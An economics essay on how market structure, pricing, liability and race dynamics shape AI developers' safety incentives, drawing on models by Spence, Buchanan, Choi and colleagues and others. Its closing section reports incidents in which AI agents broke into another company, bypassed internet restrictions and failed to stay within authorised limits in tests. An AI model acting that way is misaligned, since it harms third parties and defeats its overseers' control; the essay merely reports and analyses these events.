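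Market power affects the gap between marginal and average users, because prices and rivals determine who the marginal user is. It has no direct effect on what users can perceive, although it can make a firm's reputation worth more where users eventually notice failures. Changing the number of developers does not make any developer's revenue reflect outsiders' losses, but it does change how many people use AI models, and so how much harm the models do.

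### Who is the marginal buyer of an AI model?

Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing for it. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026) reports that OpenAI has about 100 million paying customers, 8.5 percent of its weekly users, which leaves more than a billion who use it free. OpenAI has started to earn money from free users through advertising, which it first showed to adults on its Free and Go plans, according to 24 Kanal's *Реклама в ChatGPT вже приносить OpenAI мільярд доларів у річному вимірі*. Mynavi News' *OpenAIの広告事業、わずか200日で10億ドル規模に成長* (2026) reports that this business reached an annual rate of $1 billion about 200 days after it began. That is less than a dollar a year for each free user.

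With its price fixed at zero, OpenAI is like Spence's price-controlled firm, which gains from an improvement only through the additional people it attracts. Suppose an improvement is worth $5 a year to each of a billion free users and attracts 10 million more. Each year, the existing users gain $5 billion and OpenAI earns less than $10 million in extra advertising. It would earn more if some of the new users later subscribed. But a safeguard that ends conversations early would cost it money, because it could show fewer advertisements.

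A subscriber compares the paid plan with the free one. If OpenAI makes both equally safer, the difference between them stays the same, and so does the price the marginal subscriber will pay. Doing so is therefore profitable only if it keeps people from moving to another company's chatbot.

Anthropic depends much more on customers who pay for what they use. They brought in about $3.8 billion in 2025, compared with $789 million from subscriptions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). These customers decide task by task whether to use the model, so the price reflects how much safety matters in the last task worth giving it, as with the last litres of water in Sheshinski's household.

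The marginal task, meaning the last one a customer gives the model, could be trivial or dangerous. If a bank uses a model for payments and, because the model is cheap, also for sorting old emails, the marginal task is sorting emails, and the developer has too little reason to make payments safe. But a cautious bank might start with the emails and hand over payments only when it trusts the model. Payments are then the marginal task, and the developer may provide more safety than the bank's other work needs.

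*What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks from AI* (Indian Express, 2026) reports that by September 2026, the customers Anthropic had a year earlier were spending about nine times as much. New tasks from existing customers therefore matter a lot to Anthropic, but these figures don't show which tasks customers added last. OpenAI's recent pricing suggests that some marginal work is routine. According to PYMNTS, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra model costs half as much as two others in its range and is meant for high-volume tasks such as data entry and invoice processing.

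Large companies are the most likely to pay for safety. An analyst quoted in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* estimates that business customers provide roughly 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. The Indian Express reports that more than 1,900 customers each spent at least $1 million in the year to September 2026. Muppidi and Hirsch report in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and that many customers could reduce or cancel their spending at any time.

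If a developer negotiates with such a customer individually, that customer is the marginal buyer of its own contract. The developer can charge up to $1 million more for an improvement worth $1 million to the customer, so the gap between marginal and average valuations closes. A company that gives the model millions of tasks also sees more of its rare failures, which narrows the gap between the model's perceived and actual safety.

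Some of the reward for a safer model still goes to other firms. Amazon and Google handled 47 percent of Anthropic's sales in 2025 through their cloud services and, by Reuters' calculation, collected about 16 cents of each dollar of those sales. At that rate, Anthropic would keep about 84 cents of every extra dollar that customers paid through those services for a safer model.

A developer that earns most of its money from large companies should therefore provide more reliability than an otherwise similar developer that depends on free users. Nobody has tested this prediction. It also doesn't extend to harm to outsiders, because a large company has little more reason than a free user to pay to prevent an attack on somebody else.

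### Why a monopolist may do less harm

Economists' usual remedy for harm to outsiders is a tax equal to the harm that each extra unit does. James Buchanan pointed out in 1969 that this can backfire with a monopolist, which already sells too little. As Microeconomic Insights' *Can market based regulation reduce greenhouse gas emissions?* explains, the tax makes the monopolist sell even less, and buyers and the firm may lose more than outsiders gain. Buchanan therefore argued for charging firms the full cost of harm only in "situations of competition".

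By restricting sales, a monopolist also limits the harm it does. O'Reilly's *17.4 Market Structure and Externalities*, a textbook chapter, states that a competitive market always produces too much of a harmful good, while a market without full competition may produce too much or too little.

The earlier comparison of a monopolist with two rivals that compete on price shows how this affects AI safety, if safety is the quality and users perceive it correctly. Each user of a model with safety s causes outsiders harm of h(1 − s), so h is the harm from one user of a model with no safety.

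| | Monopolist | Two rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | 0.25 | 0.253 and 0.048 |
| Share of people who use each model | 50% | 52.5% and 26.25% |
| Welfare before harm | 0.0625 | 0.0692 |
| Harm to outsiders | 0.375h | 0.642h |
| Welfare if h = 0.01 | 0.059 | 0.063 |
| Welfare if h = 0.05 | 0.044 | 0.037 |
| Welfare if h = 0.15 | 0.006 | −0.027 |

Competition adds 0.0067 to welfare before counting harm to outsiders, but it also adds 0.267h of harm, so total welfare is lower than under monopoly once h exceeds about 0.025. At that level, the harm to outsiders from each user of the monopolist's model equals about 15 percent of what the user pays. About four-fifths of the extra harm comes from more people using AI models, and the rest from the lower average safety of the models they use.

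Competition stops being worthwhile at such a low level of harm because the second firm's model is worth so little to its users. Even the customer who values it most values it at only 0.023, because it has so little of the quality that people pay for. Once h exceeds about 0.024, each user does more harm to outsiders than the model is worth to that user.

Even so, the monopolist's outcome is far from the best. With h at 0.025, a planner would choose a safety level of 0.52 and supply 98 percent of people. Total harm would be 0.465h, more than under the monopolist, but welfare would be about twice as high because many more people would have a good model.

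#### Charging a monopolist for the harm

If h is 0.05 and the monopolist has to pay for all the harm its users do to outsiders, it raises safety from 0.25 to 0.267. It also raises its price, and the share of people who use the model falls from 50 to 43 percent. Harm falls, but so does welfare, from 0.044 to 0.039. The full charge lowers welfare whenever h is below about 0.17, the level above which the monopolist's model would do more harm than good without the charge.

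A regulator could avoid this by giving the money back in proportion to the number of users. Suppose the monopolist still pays for the harm but receives a fixed 0.036 per user. Serving another user now costs it nothing on balance, so it keeps selling to half the population. Making the model safer still reduces what it pays for harm, so it raises safety to 0.275. Welfare rises to 0.047.

Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan examined Buchanan's problem in the American cement industry, which emits a lot of carbon and has few producers in each region. *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics* simulates how plants would open, expand and close under different carbon policies. Microeconomic Insights reports that if carbon did $45 of harm per ton, the best tax would be only $15 per ton in inland markets, where foreign cement hardly competes, and $5 on the coast, where untaxed imports would replace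 some of the lost output. Giving producers free permits in proportion to their output worked much better than making them buy every permit, for the same reason that the payment per user works.

Wallace Oates and Diana Strassmann argued in 1984 that the benefits of such a tax would probably far exceed the losses from market power. Their argument is stronger for AI if developers can make models much safer at low cost, and if prices are close to the cost of serving users, which keeps sales near the best level. Korinek and Vipra found in *Concentrating Intelligence* (November 2024) that the leading developers had very similar models and, according to many observers, barely covered their variable costs.

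Margins seem to have grown since then. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic's spending on computing fell from 201 percent of revenue in the first half of 2025 to 55 percent a year later. That spending includes training new models, so the cost of serving customers was lower. These are averages for one company and don't show how many people higher prices deter, but Buchanan's objection is stronger now than in 2024.

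### When harm doesn't grow with use

AI models can harm outsiders in ways that have little to do with the number of users, unlike cement, which does roughly the same damage per ton whoever buys it. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts AI risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic effects such as lost jobs. Everyday malfunctions and effects on jobs probably grow with use, but harm from malicious use may not.

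A monopolist's high price turns away the people who value the model least. Somebody planning a profitable cyberattack values it highly and will buy it from a monopolist as readily as from a competing firm. The monopolist's smaller sales therefore don't reduce this danger, which depends on the least safe model the attacker can get. Other dangers, such as theft of a model from its developer, exist even if the model has no customers. The table applies each case to the same two markets.

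| What the harm to outsiders depends on | Monopolist | Two rivals | Competition is worse once h exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone who uses a paid model | 0.375h | 0.642h | 0.025 |
| The same, but non-buyers use a free model with no safety | 0.875h | 0.854h | no level |
| The least safe of the paid models | 0.75h | 0.952h | 0.033 |
| Every model that exists | 0.75h | 1.698h | 0.007 |

(In the last two rows, h is the total harm from one model with no safety.)

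The second row reverses the result. If the people priced out by a monopolist use something worse instead, the high price protects nobody, and competition does slightly less harm than monopoly because more of them use a safer product. Developers already give away some models that anyone can download and modify. The number of people who would use one of these because they can't afford a commercial model therefore matters as much as the number of commercial developers.

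If each model causes harm just by existing, competition becomes worse than monopoly at a much lower level of harm. But the case for restricting sales disappears, because additional users add no harm once a monopolist has built its model. The monopolist's high price then only keeps people from using it.

### Incidents that could ruin the company

A serious incident might cost a developer far more than the damages it owes. If customers left and governments shut down its products, the owners could lose all its future profits. The return to safety would then include the reduction in the chance of such an incident, multiplied by the company's value. Reuters reports that Anthropic was seeking a valuation of about $2 trillion. At that value, lowering the chance of a ruinous incident by 0.1 percentage points would be worth $2 billion to its owners, even if no customer would pay more for the improvement.

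This return grows with a firm's future profits, so market power increases it. In the market with two rivals, the less safe firm earns about a twentieth of what the monopolist earns, so it has much less to lose from an incident. But no firm can lose more than it is worth, so a developer still has too little reason to prevent a disaster whose damage exceeds the firm's value.

Muppidi and Hirsch report that Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus about "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", which could expose the company to product liability and damage its reputation. Prospectuses list almost every risk a company can think of, so the warning is weak evidence that owners expect to lose much. Customers can cancel at any time, which makes a sudden loss of sales more plausible.

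Safety can also reduce sales. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar 2026) reports that models no more than six months old provide over 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue. PYMNTS reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, so more than $13 billion would have come from new models. If extra testing delays a release, the lost sales are part of the marginal cost of safety and could easily exceed the cost of the testing itself. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz 2026) lists the storage of customers' data among several possible reasons for Anthropic's slower growth that quarter, but doesn't estimate its effect.

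### Developers that want more than profit

A developer may care about outsiders even when nobody pays it to. Korinek and Vipra concluded in 2024 that OpenAI was not acting solely to maximize profit, because a non-profit was to receive all its profits once outside investors had earned an agreed multiple of their investment. By then, OpenAI had committed to a new structure that would leave the non-profit with only a minority stake. Mowshowitz expects Anthropic's founders to keep control of the company after it sells shares to the public, which may protect its stated aims from other shareholders.

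A monopolist that cares about harm to outsiders as much as about its own profit behaves exactly as it would if it had to pay for the harm. With h at 0.05, safety rises from 0.25 to 0.267 and profit falls by about 4 percent. Buchanan's problem also arises, because the monopolist raises its price and serves fewer people. To choose as a planner would, it would have to care about its users' gains as much as about outsiders' losses.

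Developers provide some safety that few customers would pay for. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. They also report that most risk management was still voluntary. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic delayed training a powerful model because of security concerns. Concern for outsiders could explain these actions, but so could fear of lawsuits, new laws or a ruinous incident.

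What rivals do may also limit such aims. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will let outside evaluators work inside it but will not slow the development of new models unless the whole industry does. He thinks the filing plays down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. A prospectus is meant to sell shares, so it may understate how much profit the founders would give up.

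## Would fewer AI developers make safer models?

In the earlier comparison of a monopolist with two rivals, the monopolist did less harm mainly because fewer people used its model. The number of developers may also affect what each one does before release, such as how long it tests its model and how many engineers it assigns to safety. Economists and computer scientists have begun to model these decisions, but their answers differ, largely because some study everyday errors that a paying customer notices and others study a disaster that could hit everyone.

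### When the rivals are the developer's customers

In Tsoy's model, a single developer sells access to its AI model to several competing client firms. The analysis leaves out catastrophic errors and covers everyday ones, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving wrong legal advice about cancelling a booking. These errors can lead to fines for the agency or damage its reputation, and the agency can reduce them by collecting safety data to train its own version of the AI model.

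An agency that makes fewer errors has lower costs, so it sells more, partly by taking customers from its rivals. The agencies as a group gain nothing when customers move from one to another. Suppose five agencies sell close substitutes (0.8 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical). In Tsoy's formulas, when one agency gains a dollar by cutting its errors, the other four together lose about 73 cents. If doubling the safety data halves the errors, each agency's chatbot uses about 1.9 times as much data as would maximize the agencies' joint profit.

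Adding a few more agencies makes the chatbots less safe, because each agency sells less and so saves less by preventing errors. In this example, going from two agencies to five cuts the safety data behind each chatbot by a fifth. But the developer's own safety work benefits all its clients, so the developer does more of it as the number of agencies grows. Eventually it does so much that the agencies stop training their own versions, and from then on, adding agencies makes the chatbots safer.

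The developer earns a return on safety only through the access fee it negotiates with each client. If it can bargain for half of what a client gains from the model, it considers only half of what its safety work saves that client when deciding how much of that work to do. The clients would be better off paying for more of this work together, but each negotiates alone, and data that one client paid for would also benefit the others.

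If the clients train their own versions, the developer's shortfall in safety investment wastes money but doesn't make the chatbots less safe, because the clients make up for it. (In Laufer and colleagues' model, a weak safety floor backfires because a firm can similarly leave safety work to the other.) If the clients rely entirely on the developer, a shortfall does lower safety. But the fee also reflects what each client gains at its rivals' expense, which pushes the developer's investment back up.

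The competition in this economic model is between travel agencies, and a merger between AI developers wouldn't change it, so the model doesn't show whether several developers would make safer AI than one.

### When the firms choose a release date

In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study a firm with a finished AI model. Nobody can be sure before release whether the model is safe. Releasing a safe model earns the firm a profit, while releasing an unsafe one causes a catastrophe, after which the firm withdraws it. The firm can delay release to test the model but can't make it any safer, so its only decision is when to release it, if at all.

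Suppose that a single firm would earn $100 million from a safe model, that consumers would gain another $200 million, and that an unsafe model would do $900 million of harm. If the firm must decide once whether to release the model, without testing it, society gains on average when the probability that the model is unsafe is below 25 percent. A firm liable for all the harm releases the model only if that probability is below 10 percent, because it pays for all the harm but receives only a third of the benefit. If it is liable for $300 million, a third of the harm, its cutoff rises to 25 percent, the same as society's. If it can pay only $100 million, its cutoff is 50 percent.

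Choi and colleagues show that the same condition aligns a monopolist with society when it can also wait and test. The harm it doesn't pay for, divided by the harm it does pay for, must equal the consumers' gain divided by its profit. Charging a monopolist for all the harm makes it too cautious, as with Buchanan's tax.

#### Why rivals may release too early

Suppose two firms each have such a model, with a 30 percent chance of being unsafe and a $300 million liability if it is. Releasing immediately loses $20 million on average, while one period of testing shows for certain whether a model is safe. If the firms merged, they would wait for the test results.

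They may not if they are rivals. Choi and colleagues assume that the first firm to release keeps more than half of the market when its rival enters, because it has gathered data from users who would find it costly to switch. In this example, the first firm keeps 80 percent. Firms that release at the same time split the market and any liability, and second-period profits count as much as first-period profits. The table shows one firm's expected profit in millions of dollars.

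| Risks of the two models | The firm | Rival waits | Rival releases immediately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Waits | 45.5 | 30.8 |
| | Releases immediately | 40.2 | 35.5 |
| Identical | Waits | 35.0 | 14.0 |
| | Releases immediately | 36.0 | 25.0 |

If the risks are independent, each firm waits if it expects the other to wait and releases if it expects the other to release. Choi and colleagues describe the case where both release as a race driven by the fear of missing out. If the risks are identical, so that either both models are safe or neither is, each firm earns more by releasing immediately, whatever its rival does. Both then release and earn $25 million, although they would have earned $35 million if both had waited.

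Shared risks make a race more likely because a head start helps a developer only if both models turn out to be safe. If only one model is safe, its developer has the market to itself even without a head start. If each model has a 70 percent chance of being safe, both are safe 49 percent of the time when the risks are independent and 70 percent of the time when they are identical. Choi and colleagues think AI developers' risks are probably correlated because their models have become so similar.

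A merger would prevent this race only because an early release loses money. If the liability were $100 million, an untested release would be profitable on average, and a merged firm would release immediately too.

#### Why rivals may wait too long

When tests are unreliable, releasing a model reveals dangers that testing would miss. If two firms' models carry identical risks, one firm's release is also a free and perfect test of the other's model. Suppose tests catch 85 percent of unsafe models and the first firm to release keeps only 55 percent of the market. Each firm would earn $25 million if both released immediately and about $22.5 million if both waited. If only one released immediately, it would earn $18.5 million and the firm that waited would earn $31.5 million. So both wait, even though both would earn more if both released immediately.

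Waiting may still be better for everyone else. With the same $200 million gain for consumers, immediate release is better for society only if a catastrophe would cause less than about $970 million in harm. Choi and colleagues conclude that both firms should wait if the harm is large enough and the two periods matter about equally.

A firm can learn from its rival's failure only if it survives that failure. *The Suicide Region*, by David Tan, models the race between the United States and China to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. If either country's failure could destroy both, a country can't protect itself by letting the other go first.

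### When safety slows a developer down

Choi and colleagues assume that firms can't improve their AI models. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of catastrophe if it does. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

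A much simpler contest than theirs shows how this can happen. Suppose each firm's chance of being first equals its share of the industry's total spending on speed. The winner's chance of causing a catastrophe equals the fraction of its own resources that it spent on speed. The winner gains $100 billion if its AGI is safe, and a catastrophe costs every firm $100 billion.

| Number of equal firms | Resources spent on speed, and chance of catastrophe | Each firm's expected gain | Expected gain of a firm that drops out while the others continue |
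|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | $20 billion | −$20 billion |
| 3 | 25% | $0 | −$25 billion |
| 5 | 29% | −$14 billion | −$29 billion |

With five firms, each would prefer that nobody built AGI, but none gains by leaving the race. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win, as Dziuda also explains in a summary by her university (UChicago Harris, 2026). In this example, the expected gain turns negative at three firms, the number that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the critical market size.

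Giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, always makes AGI arrive sooner. With few firms in the race, it can also make AGI safer, because each firm has more to devote to safety, but above the critical size it makes AGI more dangerous. Limiting developers' access to chips could therefore make AGI less safe in a concentrated industry.

Firms can also gain by committing to caution. If one of the two firms in the example publicly and irreversibly limits its spending on speed to 10 percent, the other does best by cutting its own from 20 to about 15 percent. The chance of catastrophe then falls from 20 to 13 percent. The committed firm is less likely to win, but its expected gain rises from $20 billion to $22 billion. The other firm's rises to $38 billion.

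Delay has no downside in the example, so a lone developer would put no resources into speed and never finish. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues treat speed as valuable in itself, and they find that consolidation improves welfare only in some circumstances and that adding a developer can help if it is a cautious public one. These results assume that safety work takes resources away from speed. If the same work also made a model more useful, customers would pay for some of it and the conflict would be weaker.

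### When safety demands let newcomers in

The number of developers may also depend on what the public demands of them. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) compares an established company with a newcomer. Each decides how much of its training data to label with the most useful answers and how much with the safest. The two goals partly conflict, so training for safety makes the model less useful. The public and regulators watch the established company more closely, so it has to meet a stricter safety standard to protect its reputation.

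The newcomer can therefore build a more useful model with less data. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that it needs only a finite amount, even if the established company has infinite data. With parameter values based on language models, if the established company increases its data tenfold, the newcomer at first must also increase its own data tenfold to keep up. Once the established company has more data, another tenfold increase requires the newcomer to increase its own by a factor of only about 5.6, and eventually the newcomer needs no additional data.

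The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly as its safety limit approaches the established company's. If the established company has unlimited data, halving the gap between the two limits multiplies the data the newcomer needs by nearly eight, and by fifteen or more once the limits are close. A strict rule that exempts small developers could therefore increase their number, while a uniform rule would protect the established company. In this model, more competition comes with lower safety because the unequal rule lets the newcomer succeed by doing less safety training.

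The market could also shrink to one developer without any such rule. *Pricing Foundational Models and Pretraining Data in Knowledge Economy* (He, Yang and Zhao, 2026) finds that a small lead in capability can let one firm win all the less skilled workers who use AI, but its model does not include safety.

### Choosing quality and choosing a date

| Model | What safety means | Who rewards it | Who bears the harm | What firms choose |
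|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tsoy | Few everyday errors | Client firms | Client firms | Amount of safety data |
| Jagadeesan and colleagues | Answers that stay within a safety limit | Public and regulators | Not modelled | Mix of training data |
| Choi and colleagues | Whether a finished model is dangerous | Courts, through liability | Mostly the public | Release date |
| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Lower risk of catastrophe from AGI | Firms, as protection for themselves | Everyone | Split between speed and safety |

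The results of Tsoy and of Jagadeesan and colleagues, like Spence's, come from firms' choice of quality, and firms in these models gain nothing by being early. In Choi and colleagues' model, firms compete only on timing, since nothing a firm does changes how safe its AI model is. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues combine quality and timing, because their firms choose how safe to be and lose time by being safer.

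Having fewer developers would therefore improve safety most where being first is very valuable and a firm would itself suffer from a catastrophe it caused. It would do little for everyday reliability, which customers reward, and would not directly reduce harm that even a single developer would ignore.

### How developers behaved in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company dropped a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over a competitor. We would expect this in a race, because a company that stops alone gives up its chance of winning while the danger from its rivals remains. The company could also have made the change to avoid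 losing revenue.

Choi and colleagues cite a letter by Mrinank Sharma, a safety researcher who left Anthropic the same month. He wrote that people there "constantly face pressures to set aside what matters most". The passage they quote doesn't mention competitors, and Sharma says he saw the same thing in himself and in society, so it is weak evidence about rivalry.

Other events seem to go against the idea of a race. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Another incident in September led OpenAI to pause training and other work with tools for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment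 and security efforts* (2026) that it had also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says that OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorized to do.

These decisions fit Choi and colleagues' model, in which a firm never releases an AI model that its test shows to be unsafe, however many rivals it has. Competition matters earlier, when a firm decides whether to wait for the test. A firm that cared only about profit might also stop for fear of lawsuits, lost customers or regulators. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports that an official confirmed the investigation on 30 September.

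The developers' pledges on outside evaluators resemble the commitments in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Yeni Şafak's *Top AI leaders back Amodei's call to slow frontier development* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, agreed and made the same pledge. But evaluators don't slow a company down unless it acts on what they find. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg suggested that the industry didn't need to slow down, although he said Meta had delayed one of its models for safety reasons.

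Developers have also supported safety rules that would apply to all of them. Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026) describes one such request. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that companies may want common rules because they reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety in order to keep up with rivals. The rules might also suit large companies that can more easily afford to comply.

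None of this shows whether fewer developers would be safer, because nobody can see what the same companies would have done with fewer competitors. Studies of airlines and hospitals could compare many markets, but the leading AI developers compete in largely one world market. The public also sees only some of their decisions, since a company that pauses after an incident has good reason to announce it, while one that cut its testing short to beat a rival would probably keep quiet.

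Records of how long each developer tested its models could be compared with its rivals' launch dates to help show whether competition shortens testing. If it does, the time between the end of training and release should fall when a rival is about to launch. Developers hold most of these records, but outside evaluators working inside the companies could see them and, if their agreements allow it, publish what they find.
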